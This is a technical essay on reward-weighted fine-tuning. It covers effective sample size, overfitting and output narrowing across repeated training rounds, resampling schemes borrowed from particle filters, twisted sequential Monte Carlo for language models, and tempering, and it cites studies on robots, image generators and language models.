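A model overfits when it learns details of particular completions that don't carry over to new ones, such as an odd phrase in the top-scoring answer. Overfitting shows when the weighted loss keeps falling on the training completions while rising on held-out completions from the same source. It gets worse with each pass over the same batch, and training on fresh completions at every step largely prevents it. The held-out set has to be large because its weights are just as concentrated. If its ESS is 3, its loss depends mostly on about three completions.

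Gradient noise is present from the first update. To measure it, the trainer can compute updates from two independent batches, without applying either, and compare their directions. Let g² be the squared length of the average gradient, and s² the total variance of single-completion gradients around it. If the weights are unrelated to the gradients, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is about

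g² / (g² + s²/ESS)

If s² is 20 times g², the cosine is 0.76 at an ESS of 64 but only 0.11 at an ESS of 2.56, the value for the earlier batch of eight completions at β = 1. Noise tends to cancel over many small steps on fresh batches, so a lower learning rate and a longer run reduce its effect. They don't remove the bias from small groups, so training still fits soft best-of-N instead of the tilted distribution.

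To detect narrowing, the trainer has to draw new completions after each round and count the distinct answers. Measuring accuracy over several attempts also helps detect it. If the model solves more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 64 attempts, it has become more reliable but less varied. Larger batches reduce overfitting and noise, but they don't prevent narrowing caused by the tilt itself.

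### Overfitting in robot control

The main controlled evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained policies from recorded actions alone. They fitted a value function, which predicts the reward that follows an action, then compared ways of using it to train a policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates each recorded action with weight exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. DDPG+BC, a policy-gradient method without these weights, shifts the policy's action toward higher predicted value, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

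Park and colleagues tested eight environments with two kinds of value function in each, making 16 settings. In each setting, they separately varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy, and repeated every combination with eight random seeds, for a total of 15,488 runs. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting as a match one where it scored 52 and AWR 53. The exception was a task of moving objects using camera images, where AWR scored 23 and DDPG+BC 20. The largest gaps were on a walking robot whose data came from aimless exploration, where DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR 99 with one of the value functions.

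These scores don't measure the damage from a low ESS, because Park and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for every combination of data sizes. Their options included plain imitation with equal weights, so the tuning could avoid concentrated weights wherever they did harm.

In a separate, more direct test, Park and colleagues compared training and validation losses on a maze task with the smallest dataset, 100,000 recorded steps, and an inverse temperature (1/β) of 3. AWR overfitted severely, which they attribute to a few high-advantage actions dominating the training. An action with a weight of e¹⁰, for example, counts as much as about 3,000 actions with a weight of e².

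Park and colleagues give two other reasons for AWR's poor results. One is that AWR averages over good actions instead of choosing among them. Their policies output a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, so the best fit in each state is centered on the weighted average of the recorded actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average may take it into the obstacle. The average also can't go beyond the range of the recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC can follow the value function further. This explanation fits the walking robot well, since the recorded actions were poor and AWR's actions stayed close to zero while DDPG+BC's were more spread out. Averaging matters much less for language models, which can give each of two tokens half the probability.

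The other reason is that AWR's weights are never negative. Training therefore pulls the policy towards every recorded action, including the bad ones. In continuous control, each exact state usually appears only once in the data, so a large enough network can memorise the action for every state. The final policy is then the same as under plain imitation, whatever the weights. The same can happen to a language model trained on one completion per prompt. With several completions to the same prompt, raising the probability of one leaves less for the others, so the weights still affect the final policy.

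Either a low ESS or memorisation could explain the overfitting in the maze test. A sweep over temperatures on the same data would help to tell them apart. Memorisation can happen even with equal weights, but if a low ESS is the cause, the gap between training and validation loss should grow as β falls. Another check would be to train with equal weights on a random subset as large as the ESS and see whether the gap is similar.

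A third method in the study imitates all the data with equal weights, then draws up to 64 actions at run time and takes the one with the highest predicted value, as in best-of-N. The equal weights keep the ESS at its maximum during training. This method scored higher than AWR in nine settings, lower in six and the same in one. If uneven weights were AWR's main problem, it should have beaten AWR more consistently, but this evidence is indirect because the two methods also differ in other ways.

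Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) had raised the same concern in an earlier paper, *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their method gave the policy a target reward as an extra input, so that it could learn from good and bad attempts without weighting them. They argued that exponential weights necessarily reduce the ESS when many attempts get very small weights. But when they added such weights to their method, it did substantially better on the benchmarks than without them, and about as well as AWR. They write that the lower ESS was not a problem on these tasks.

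The difference may come from how often each method reused its data. Kumar and colleagues collected 2,000 new steps per iteration and kept the latest 100,000. At their settings, the policy trained on each step about 130 times before newer data replaced it. In Park and colleagues' maze task, a full run used each step of the smallest dataset about 10,000 times. The 2019 benchmarks were also simple, and neither paper reports the ESS of its weights. Together, the two papers suggest that concentrated weights are more dangerous with a small, fixed dataset than with a steady supply of new data.

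### How repeated rounds compound

Sampling fresh data from the updated model each round reduces overfitting but can narrow the model's output distribution. If each round fits its target exactly, it multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizes them, so after k rounds the model πₖ is proportional to π₀ exp(kr/β), where π₀ is the starting model. If one completion's reward is Δ higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β) each round.

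The first round reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and every later round moves the model further past it. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence from the starting model after k rounds is k²σ²/(2β²). If σ equals β, this divergence is half a nat after one round and 50 nats after ten. To stay at the original optimum, the trainer can multiply each reward weight by π₀(x)/πₖ(x) or add a penalty for leaving the starting model.

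The ESS can improve while this happens. The next table shows four rounds at β = 1 for the earlier model, which has three possible completions with initial probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The ESS fraction is for a large batch drawn at the start of each round.

| Round | ESS fraction | Probability of the best completion afterwards | Chance that two new completions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
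| 1 | 51% | 37% | 66% |
| 2 | 65% | 71% | 44% |
| 3 | 86% | 90% | 19% |
| 4 | 95% | 96% | 7% |

The weights become more even because the model increasingly writes the same completion.

With a right-or-wrong reward, exact tilting increases the total probability of correct answers but doesn't change their relative proportions. If the model loses variety among its correct answers, something else must be the cause, possibly the limited number of samples.

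Suppose all answers are equally good, so that only random scoring errors make the weights uneven, and the model refits exactly to each weighted batch. Two draws from the weighted batch pick the same completion with probability 1/ESS, and otherwise are as likely to differ as two draws from the previous model. On average, the chance that two answers differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/ESS each round. After ten rounds, 85 per cent of the original chance remains if the ESS is 64, 26 per cent if it is 8, and 0.1 per cent if it is 2. A real network moves only part of the way towards each batch and generalises between prompts, so it should lose variety more slowly. Larger batches reduce this loss but do not affect how the tilt compounds.

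### Repeated rounds in image models

Most experiments on repeated rounds of reward weighting use image generators. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image by following a learned velocity field. They proved that if each round fits the weighted distribution exactly, the model's distribution after n rounds is proportional to the starting distribution times the weight to the nth power. If a single image has the highest reward, the model eventually produces only that image. To prevent this, they penalized the difference between the trained model's velocity field and the original model's.

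In a small test, a generator of handwritten digits was trained to produce only even numbers. A lower temperature made the digits less varied, and a stronger penalty restored variety without much loss of reward. In another test, Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, was fine-tuned on the prompt "a cat in the sky". The reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Diversity was measured as the average distance between CLIP's numerical representations of 64 generated images.

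| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| Reward weighting, no penalty | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| Reward weighting, with penalty | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT, no penalty | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT, with penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |

Weight collapse is unlikely to explain the loss of variety under reward weighting. Fan and colleagues used an inverse temperature of 0.1 in these experiments, so an image that scored five points higher than another had only 1.65 times its weight. If scores within a round were roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, the ESS would have been about 91 per cent of the batch. Over many rounds, mild weights can still add up to a strong preference for high-scoring images.

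Compounding doesn't explain all the results either. By itself, it should raise reward and reduce variety, but the penalty improved both. RAFT, which trains on the top-ranked samples, lost more than half the original diversity while its reward rose by only 0.6 points. Something other than the tilt must have narrowed its outputs, perhaps the small number of images it kept. The numbers come from one prompt, and CLIP provided both the reward and the diversity measure, so they don't establish whether people would prefer the images.

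*SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that positive weights are themselves a cause of collapse. Its method, Stable Signed Flow Reinforcement, weights each image by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Images with below-average rewards get negative weights, as in GRPO. Negative weights on a squared error can make the loss fall without bound, so the method also limits how far the velocity field may drift from a reference model.

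Liao and colleagues tested the role of negative weights by setting them to zero while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, and each round used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt. Without negative weights, training collapsed with or without the drift penalty, but it was stable when they were kept.

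Weight collapse can't easily explain this result. If rewards are roughly Gaussian, setting the negative weights to zero leaves an ESS of about 7.6 for 24 images, with about a fifth of the weight on the top image. The ESS formula only makes sense for weights that are never negative. Advantages sum to zero within a group, so the formula gives zero for the signed weights, even though training with them was stable.

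The two papers use different penalties, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether a penalty can prevent collapse under positive weights. Fan and colleagues compare the trained model with the frozen original, which limits how far it can move in total. Liao and colleagues compare it with a running average of its own recent parameters. This average moves with the model, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but lets small changes add up. Their result therefore doesn't show that a penalty tied to the original model would fail.

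Signed weights also favour high rewards in every round, so their success suggests that compounding isn't the only factor. One possible factor is the noise that positive weights add by making the model imitate its own samples. Without a fixed anchor, the resulting errors can accumulate over rounds. Signed weights largely remove this imitation, but they don't guarantee stability. RAM, another method in the comparison, has gradients equivalent to signed weighting plus a penalty, and it collapsed on a 9-billion-parameter model after round 300.

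Liao and colleagues also checked scores they had not used in training. After 500 rounds of training on the summed scores of three reward models, the 2.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.18 to 12.12 on the preference model HPSv3 and from 1.02 to 1.67 on another, ImageReward. These gains make it less likely that training only exploited errors in the reward models, although all the judges are automated and may share errors. The method also worked on a 64-billion-parameter model.

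### Narrowing onto the wrong answer

A model can also concentrate on a mediocre answer even when scoring is perfect, samples are unlimited and the weights are fairly even. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*. Their model chooses among K answers to a single question. In training, they weight each answer directly by its reward, without an exponential, and take S gradient steps towards the reward-weighted target before sampling from the updated model again.

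They proved that for any fixed S, the model eventually puts all its probability on the best answer. In the long run, the gap between its average reward and the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. But if the best answer starts out rare, the time to get there depends heavily on S. When S is 1, each step changes the logit of answer a (the number that determines its probability) by

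η π(a) (μ(a) − J)

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the current probability of the answer, μ(a) its reward and J the model's average reward. The factor π(a) makes training slow to promote rare answers, however good they are.

In one simulation with ten possible answers, the best has a reward of 1, the second-best 0.7 and the others 0.3. The best starts with a probability of 1 per cent and the second-best with about 5 per cent. At the first step, the logit of the second-best answer rises about three times as fast as that of the best. With S = 1, the model moved to the second-best answer and stayed there for a long time, but with S = 512 it moved steadily towards the best. If each round fits its target fully, the ratio of the best answer's probability to the second-best's grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, every round, however rare the best answer is.

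Wang and colleagues proved that if the best of K answers starts with a small probability x, the number of steps needed with S = 1 grows at least as fast as x^(−(K−1)). If S is proportional to 1/x, the number of steps grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). For three answers and x = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 10,000 and 460 steps.

Taking many steps on one set of samples helps in this analysis because the samples are unlimited. With a finite batch, it increases overfitting, and the best answer may not appear in the batch. Wang and colleagues did not test language models and left finite samples to future work. But their analysis shows that a high ESS and a narrowing range of answers don't mean the model has found the best one.

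### Evidence from language models

Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, describe a similar feedback loop in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Such a model can reach the same text by filling in its words in different orders, or paths. If two paths lead to equally good answers but training happens to sample one more often, that path gets more positive updates, and the model then samples it even more. They call this trajectory locking and prove that when a model loses paths, the remaining ones limit how many distinct solutions it can reach.

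They also argue that normalising reward weights within the current group of completions makes the problem worse, because any completion missing from the group gets no gradient. Their method uses a small extra network to learn the normalising constant Z for each prompt, then trains the model to match its log-probabilities to those of the starting model's tilted distribution. The starting model stays frozen in this target, so the tilt doesn't compound.

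Ahmadi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge which of two sets of 16 answers contained the wider range of solution methods. On competition mathematics, counting only correct solutions, it rated their model's set more varied on 12.4 per cent of problems and the original model's on 5.1 per cent, with ties on the rest. On programming problems, the figures were 31.2 and 19.3 per cent. The training rewards depended only on whether an answer was correct, so exact tilting would not have changed the proportions among correct answers. The gain in variety must therefore come from some other part of the training.

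With ESPO, a method that maximises reward, the variety among correct solutions was not clearly different from the original model's. Among all programming answers, right and wrong, the judge found ESPO's set more varied on 14.5 per cent of problems and the original model's on 44.2 per cent. This suggests some narrowing, but part of it may be a loss of variety among wrong answers.

ESPO doesn't train with exponential reward weights, so these results are little evidence about concentrated reward weights in particular. The method that normalises exponential reward weights within a group had not released a trained model, and Ahmadi and colleagues compare only its published accuracy. The closest language-model evidence on overfitting is still Zhou and colleagues' measurement on groups of 16 completions, but the weights there were nearly even.

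None of these studies reports the ESS of the reward weights together with the proxy and true rewards for the same training run. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, a 2026 paper, comes close but trains no model on the weights. It uses existing answers to estimate how well best-of-N would perform, weighting them by their rank under a reward model. On 3,973 mathematics word problems, the ESS falls from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. Exact best-of-N weights would give about 31 at N = 256, since their ESS is the sample size times (2N − 1)/N².

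A run that recorded the ESS, the proxy reward on new prompts, and the true reward could separate sampling problems from reward-model errors. If the ESS is low and the proxy reward fails to rise, the likely cause is overfitting or noise. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the model has learned to exploit the reward model. Repeating the run with more completions per prompt at the same temperature would be a further check, because more samples should reduce overfitting and noise but may make the exploitation worse.

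## Resampling: copying heavy samples and dropping light ones

A particle filter responds to uneven weights by resampling, which replaces each heavy particle with several equally weighted copies and drops most of the light ones. A trainer can do the same with completions, by training on five copies of a completion instead of multiplying its loss by five. Resampling helps training much less, though, because the copies in a training batch stay identical, while those in a filter soon diverge.

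### Three ways to draw the copies

*Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) describes the main schemes. All of them give a particle with normalised weight w̄ an average of Nw̄ copies, but the number varies more under some schemes than others.

- Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws with replacement.
- Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of Nw̄ in copies, then fills the remaining places at random in proportion to the leftover fractions.
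- Systematic resampling lays the normalised weights end to end on a line of length 1. It picks a random point in the first 1/N of the line, then takes the particle at that point and at every further step of 1/N.

In the earlier batch of eight completions at β = 1, the top completion has 60 per cent of the weight, so it should get 4.83 copies on average. The other seven should get between 0.24 and 0.80 each. If systematic resampling starts in the middle of the first interval, it selects the completions with rewards 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 once each and the top completion five times. Every copy now has a weight of 1/8 and the ESS formula gives 8, but the batch has only four distinct completions, and the top one still has 62.5 per cent of the influence.

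The next table compares the schemes on this batch. The last column gives the number of independent, equally weighted completions that would produce an equally noisy gradient, assuming the size of a completion's gradient is unrelated to its weight.

| Method | Copies of the top completion (mean ± standard deviation) | Different completions left, on average | Equivalent number of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
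| Weights in the loss, no resampling | – | 8 | 2.56 |
| Multinomial | 4.83 ± 1.38 | 3.5 | 2.14 |
| Residual | 4.83 ± 0.81 | 3.6 | 2.25 |
| Systematic | 4.83 ± 0.37 | 4.2 | 2.40 |

Douc and colleagues prove that residual and stratified resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. Stratified resampling picks a separate random point in each interval of length 1/N. Systematic resampling, which uses a single random starting point, usually does well but has no such guarantee. In their counter-example, two kinds of particle alternate in the list, and one kind holds 75 per cent of the weight. Half of the new particles are certain to be of the heavier kind, but the starting point decides the kind of all the others together. With 100 particles, the variance is 33 times that of multinomial resampling, and adding particles doesn't reduce it. Shuffling the list first removes the problem.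 *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites another counter-example, by Gerber and colleagues, in which systematic resampling fails to converge in the usual sense as the number of particles grows.

### Why copies help a filter but not a single round of training

Resampling improves a filter's estimate only later, when each copy moves under its own random noise. The filter then explores the region around its good guesses instead of using computation on guesses that the observations have ruled out. Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017) point out in *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that resampling itself adds no information about the hidden state.

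This takes time, and in high dimensions the weights collapse too soon. In simulations with 10,000 particles, Surace and colleagues found that the time needed to benefit from resampling levelled off as the number of dimensions grew, while the time before the weights collapsed kept shrinking. Even with resampling, the number of particles needed for a fixed accuracy rose from 13 in 10 dimensions to 6,434 in 200.

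Because every resampling step adds noise and discards particles, many filters resample only when needed. In the rule Lindsten describes, the filter computes the ESS at each step and resamples if the ESS is below a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps each particle's weight and multiplies it by the particle's next likelihood. Surace and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of N in some simulations, and half of N is another common choice.

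A single round of fine-tuning has no later step in which the copies could separate. If completion i has gradient gᵢ and receives Nᵢ copies, the average gradient of the resampled batch is Σ (Nᵢ/N) gᵢ. Each Nᵢ averages Nw̄ᵢ, so the expected gradient is Σ w̄ᵢ gᵢ, exactly what the weighted loss gives. Only the noise changes. Under the same assumption as in the table, multinomial resampling raises the variance from s²/ESS to

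s² (1/ESS + (1 − 1/ESS)/N)

where s² is the variance of a single completion's gradient. A trainer who has already computed all eight gradients therefore loses by resampling them. An overrated completion also keeps its influence, since it gets copies in proportion to its weight. The ESS rule doesn't transfer to a single round either. A low ESS may be a reason to generate more completions or to change the weights, but copying the heavy ones only makes the formula return N. A trainer who does resample should record the ESS beforehand and count the different completions afterwards.

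### Restoring variety after resampling

Repeated resampling can leave all of a filter's particles descended from a single ancestor. In Lindsten's example, 30 particles track a random walk for 25 steps. At the end, all 30 descend from one particle at step 6, so any estimate of the state at step 3 rests on a single value. Their current positions still differ because the particles have moved since step 6.

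If the particles don't move enough on their own, the filter can include an extra step that moves them. *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (2012) describes the resample-move algorithm, which Gilks and Berzuini published in 2001. After resampling, each copy takes one or more steps of a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The designer chooses a chain that leaves the target distribution unchanged, so the copies spread out without distorting the estimate. As *Approximations of the Optimal Importance Density using Gaussian Particle Flow Importance Sampling* (2014) explains, the chain doesn't have to converge, because it only has to make the copies less alike.

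The same repair is possible for completions. To move a copy of completion x, the trainer generates a new completion y from the starting model and replaces x with probability

min(1, exp((r(y) − r(x))/β))

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for building such chains. In general it requires the probabilities of x and y under both the target and the proposal, but here the starting model's probabilities cancel, so only the rewards are needed. The copy is always replaced by a completion that scores better and sometimes by one that scores worse.

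The rule works poorly when one completion scores far above the rest. If new completions resemble the seven lower ones in the batch of eight, the rule accepts about 9 per cent of them as replacements for a copy of the top completion at β = 1, and 1 per cent at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the trainer would have to generate about 100 completions to replace one copy. If the top score is a reward-model error, the rule will still rarely replace that completion, because it uses the same score.

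Smaller edits may be accepted more often, but they explore slowly. *Sequential Monte Carlo on large binary sampling spaces* (2011) reports this problem for long strings of zeros and ones, which are discrete like text. Copies become almost independent after enough steps, but the algorithm was practically unusable with chains that changed only a small part of the string at a time. The paper recommends moving the particles until their diversity stops rising. *An Adaptive Resample-Move Algorithm for Estimating Normalizing Constants* (2016) reports that moves help only when each target is close to the one before it, which is one reason to approach a strong tilt through intermediate temperatures.

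In practice, trainers restore variety by updating the model and generating new completions from it. These differ from one another, as particles do after a move step. But without an acceptance test, each round shifts the distribution further toward high-reward completions.

### Drawing minibatches in proportion to weight

Resampling has a narrower use when a trainer takes each gradient step on a minibatch, a small random part of a large stored dataset. A common method draws the minibatch uniformly and normalises the weights within it, which biases training towards plain imitation. Suppose we draw minibatches of two from the eight completions at β = 1. The top completion appears in a quarter of the possible pairs, where it has 92 per cent of the weight on average. Its share of the training is therefore 23 per cent instead of 60. With minibatches of four, its share is 39 per cent.

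Sampling completions from the whole dataset in proportion to their weights, and then training without weights, removes this bias at any minibatch size. Sampling uniformly and dividing each weight by the average over the whole dataset, instead of the sum within the minibatch, is also unbiased but usually noisier. If all gradients have the same length, the average squared length of a single draw's contribution is N/ESS times as large as under weighted sampling, or 3.1 times for the batch of eight. The earlier conclusion that resampling adds noise doesn't apply here, because both methods draw the minibatch at random.

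*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how rare, heavy samples can destabilise training. Its example is a loss with two minima, one from each of two groups in the population. The better minimum belongs to a group that makes up 60 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the data, so each of its samples needs a weight of 6. The paper's stability conditions allow a learning rate of up to 2 at this minimum with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with weights in the loss. At a learning rate of 0.5, a run with weights in the loss started near the better minimum and jumped to the worse one after a few steps, while the run with resampling stayed near the better one. The example has a single parameter and uses plain stochastic gradient descent, so it doesn't show how often this failure occurs in large networks.

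Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested weighted sampling on simulated robots. Adding data from other tasks made several methods perform worse. A robot could learn to stand from recordings of standing, walking or running separately, but failed when it trained on all three together. One hypothesis was that normalising within minibatches caused too much bias and variance on mixed data.

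To test it, they compared two versions of the same algorithm. Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) puts exponential weights in the loss and normalises them within the minibatch. Their variant instead draws actions in proportion to those weights and gives each drawn action equal weight in the loss. It recalculates a stored weight only when the item appears in a minibatch, so some weights are out of date, but they measured the resulting bias and found it limited. They tuned the learning rate and temperature for each task and averaged the results of the best settings over five random seeds. In the next table, a score of 400 means matching the best recorded attempt in all four environments, and the value functions are networks that estimate how good each action is.

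| Policy network | Value functions | Weights in the loss | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, simple | 2 | 355.9 | 331.3 |
| Large, simple | 5 | 367.3 | 355.9 |
| Large, with residual blocks | 2 | 359.5 | 347.4 |
| Large, with residual blocks | 5 | 367.5 | 364.9 |

Cetin and colleagues call the two methods "on par", although weighted sampling scored lower in all four comparisons. A larger network mattered much more, raising AWAC from 276.4 to 355.9. On a separate set of six maze datasets, weighted sampling scored higher, with totals of 440.8 against 424.8 for one network and 408.5 against 366.3 for the other. The bias of small minibatches therefore did not hold AWAC back on the mixed data, but it may matter elsewhere. Tuning the temperature could also hide the bias, since a lower β partly offsets the weaker tilt.

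Weighted sampling removes the bias, but the bias can accidentally protect against errors in the reward model. In the example with minibatches of two, it cuts the top completion's share from 60 to 23 per cent, which limits the damage if the reward model overrates that completion.

Weighted sampling can also save computation. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) used it to train a two-armed robot to fold clothes. The system limited the advantage of each recorded frame to between −2 and 2, drew frames with probability proportional to the exponential of that value, and left the action loss unweighted. It rarely loaded or decoded the images of poor frames, so most of the computation went to good actions. The same network also predicted quantities such as the chance of success, which have to reflect the original data, so Larchenko gave those predictions inverse weights to undo the sampling.

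The system came first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a 2026 competition, with a success rate of 79.6 per cent, and second in the final on real robots. Larchenko did few controlled comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much weighted sampling contributed. For language models the saving in compute would be smaller, because the trainer has already generated and scored every completion. The saving would come from the training passes, particularly if the trainer makes several over the same data.

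### Resampling unfinished completions

Resampling works for text much as it does in a particle filter if it happens during generation. The model writes several completions in parallel and pauses after every few words or reasoning steps. At each pause, the algorithm weights the unfinished texts, copies the promising ones and drops the others. The model then continues each copy differently.

The difficulty is that the reward model usually scores only finished texts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this with a twist function ψ, which estimates the future reward weight of an opening. (Sequential Monte Carlo is the general name for particle filters and related algorithms.) The ideal twist is

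ψ⋆(opening) = E[ exp(r(x)/β) ], averaged over the starting model's ways of finishing that opening

If we multiply the starting model's probability of each opening by that opening's ideal twist and renormalise, we get its probability under the tilted distribution.

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers begin with approach A, which leads to a good answer 1 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent begin with approach B, which does so half the time. A good answer has a reward weight of 20 and a bad one has a weight of 1. The ideal twists are then 1.19 for A and 10.5 for B. Resampling 64 openings in proportion to these twists raises the number that use B from about 6 to about 32. The expected number of good answers rises from about 4 to 16, although the model generates the same amount of text. But resampling can't create an opening that uses B if none of the 64 does.

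When the starting model proposes the text, the weight at each pause is the new twist divided by the previous one, and the final weight is exp(r/β) divided by the last twist. Without resampling, the weights along a text multiply to exp(r/β) because the twists cancel. With resampling, the same weights make the algorithm's estimate of the normalising constant Z unbiased for any positive twists. Its samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, though a poor twist increases the number needed.

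Computing the ideal twist would require considering every possible ending, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. Training raises the twist's value for openings drawn approximately from the tilted distribution and lowers it for openings that the current twists make more likely. The learned twist can also guide the choice of each new token, which leaves less for the weights to correct.

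### What an inaccurate estimate costs

With few particles, poor estimates can eliminate the best answers early. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, 2025) used a process reward model, which scores unfinished solutions, on mathematics problems. After 1,000 tokens, the model typically scored solutions above their actual chance of ending correctly. These early scores also made the weights too uneven, so the filter concentrated on a few openings before there was good evidence for them.

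During the first half of generation, Giannone and colleagues made the resampling weights more even whenever the ESS fell to half of N or less. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on a standard set of 128 competition problems rose from 60.2 per cent with ordinary particle filtering to 66.4 per cent, a gain of eight problems. Best-of-N scored 57.8 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain there was one problem. Runs with a higher ESS also tended to be more accurate, but this may be because harder problems lower both ESS and accuracy.

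The theoretical paper *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, February 2026) calculates how the computation needed depends on the error in the estimates. A correct estimate for an opening equals the average of the estimates one step later. Zhu and Lu measure inaccuracy by the Bellman error ε, the largest relative mismatch between the two, so neither is ever more than 1 + ε times the other.

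They prove that in the worst case, any method that samples from the model and consults such estimates needs time that grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. They also prove that resampling reaches a total variation distance of δ from the target (the largest possible error in the probability of any event) with

N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / 2δ

particles, where L is the largest factor by which the estimate changes in one step. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total time grows only like T². For 100 steps, the exponential factors are as follows.

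| Bellman error ε | Factor in the time that any method needs | Factor in the number of particles that is certain to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 570 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

The difference between the columns is so large that the theory can't be used to choose a number of particles. Even at ε = 0.01, with L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 12 million particles. In practice, the theory is useful for showing that the estimate has to become more accurate as the reasoning gets longer, to within about 1 per cent per step for 100 steps.

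Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that needs less computation. It writes one completion, using the estimates to choose each step. Its distance from the target is at most 2Tε, but the method can't become arbitrarily accurate unless the estimates are perfect. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings test on whole completions removes this limit, and the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

These results assume that the final reward is correct. Errors in the estimates for unfinished text require more computation, but the final weights can correct them if enough particles survive. An error in the final reward remains however many particles are used.

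### Training on resampled text

A trainer could generate a batch with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, resample it once more using the final weights, and fine-tune on the resulting samples, weighting them equally. This would approximate reward-weighted fine-tuning while using more of the generated text. Two recent methods use related samples, but neither trains the language model to imitate them.

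Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, look for bad completions instead of good ones. Training makes bad completions rarer, so an ordinary batch contains fewer of them to learn from. They train a second language model to produce bad completions, using a modified form of twist learning. The method weights these samples towards the current model's distribution multiplied by exp(−r/β), then lowers their probability alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update needs two sets of samples, so they gave the method half as many updates as its competitors to keep the comparison fair. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs. The method can only find completions that the reward model scores badly, so it misses bad completions that the reward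 model overrates.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, use samples from the tilted distribution to train a twist function for diffusion models of text, DNA and proteins. Importance sampling alone gave very noisy training samples. Resampling during generation gave better ones but required more reward evaluations. To save evaluations, they store the finished samples and mask different parts of each one, which produces many training examples but no new finished samples.

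Fine-tuning directly on texts from twisted sequential Monte Carlo would have two problems. Many of the texts would be correlated because they share an opening, and the ESS overstates the value of correlated completions. The process could also amplify reward errors more than a single weighting can. Each pause can raise a completion's probability by at most a factor of N, but these factors can multiply over several pauses. This makes it easier to reach both rare good answers and rare answers that the reward model overrates.

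## Tempering: reaching a strong tilt in small steps

Raising every weight to a power α below 1 makes the weights more even. For reward weights, this turns exp(r/β) into exp(αr/β), the weight for the higher temperature β/α. Statisticians call this tempering, but they use the word for two procedures that give different results.

If the trainer keeps the higher temperature throughout, the model approaches a milder tilted distribution and never reaches the original target. Tempering in stages keeps the original target. After fitting the model to the milder distribution, the trainer draws new completions from the updated model, weights them by another mild factor, and repeats the process until the factors multiply to exp(r/β).

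Tempering raises the inverse temperature a from 0 to 1/β in small steps h. If the current model matches π₀ exp(ar), up to a constant, then weighting its completions by exp(hr) gives the target for a + h. Repeating full rounds at temperature β would instead take the model further past the final target each time.

### Why each step needs new completions

If the trainer generates no new completions, the weights from the small steps multiply back to the original weights. In the earlier batch of eight completions, the top one holds 60 per cent of the weight at β = 1. Weighting by exp(0.73r) instead gives it 45 per cent, with an effective sample size (ESS) of 4.0. Suppose the trainer copies the completions in exact proportion to these weights, then weights the copies by exp(0.27r). The ESS formula gives 7.3 out of 8 for this second step, so both steps look acceptable. But the top completion again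 holds 60 per cent of the weight, because exp(0.73r) × exp(0.27r) = exp(r).

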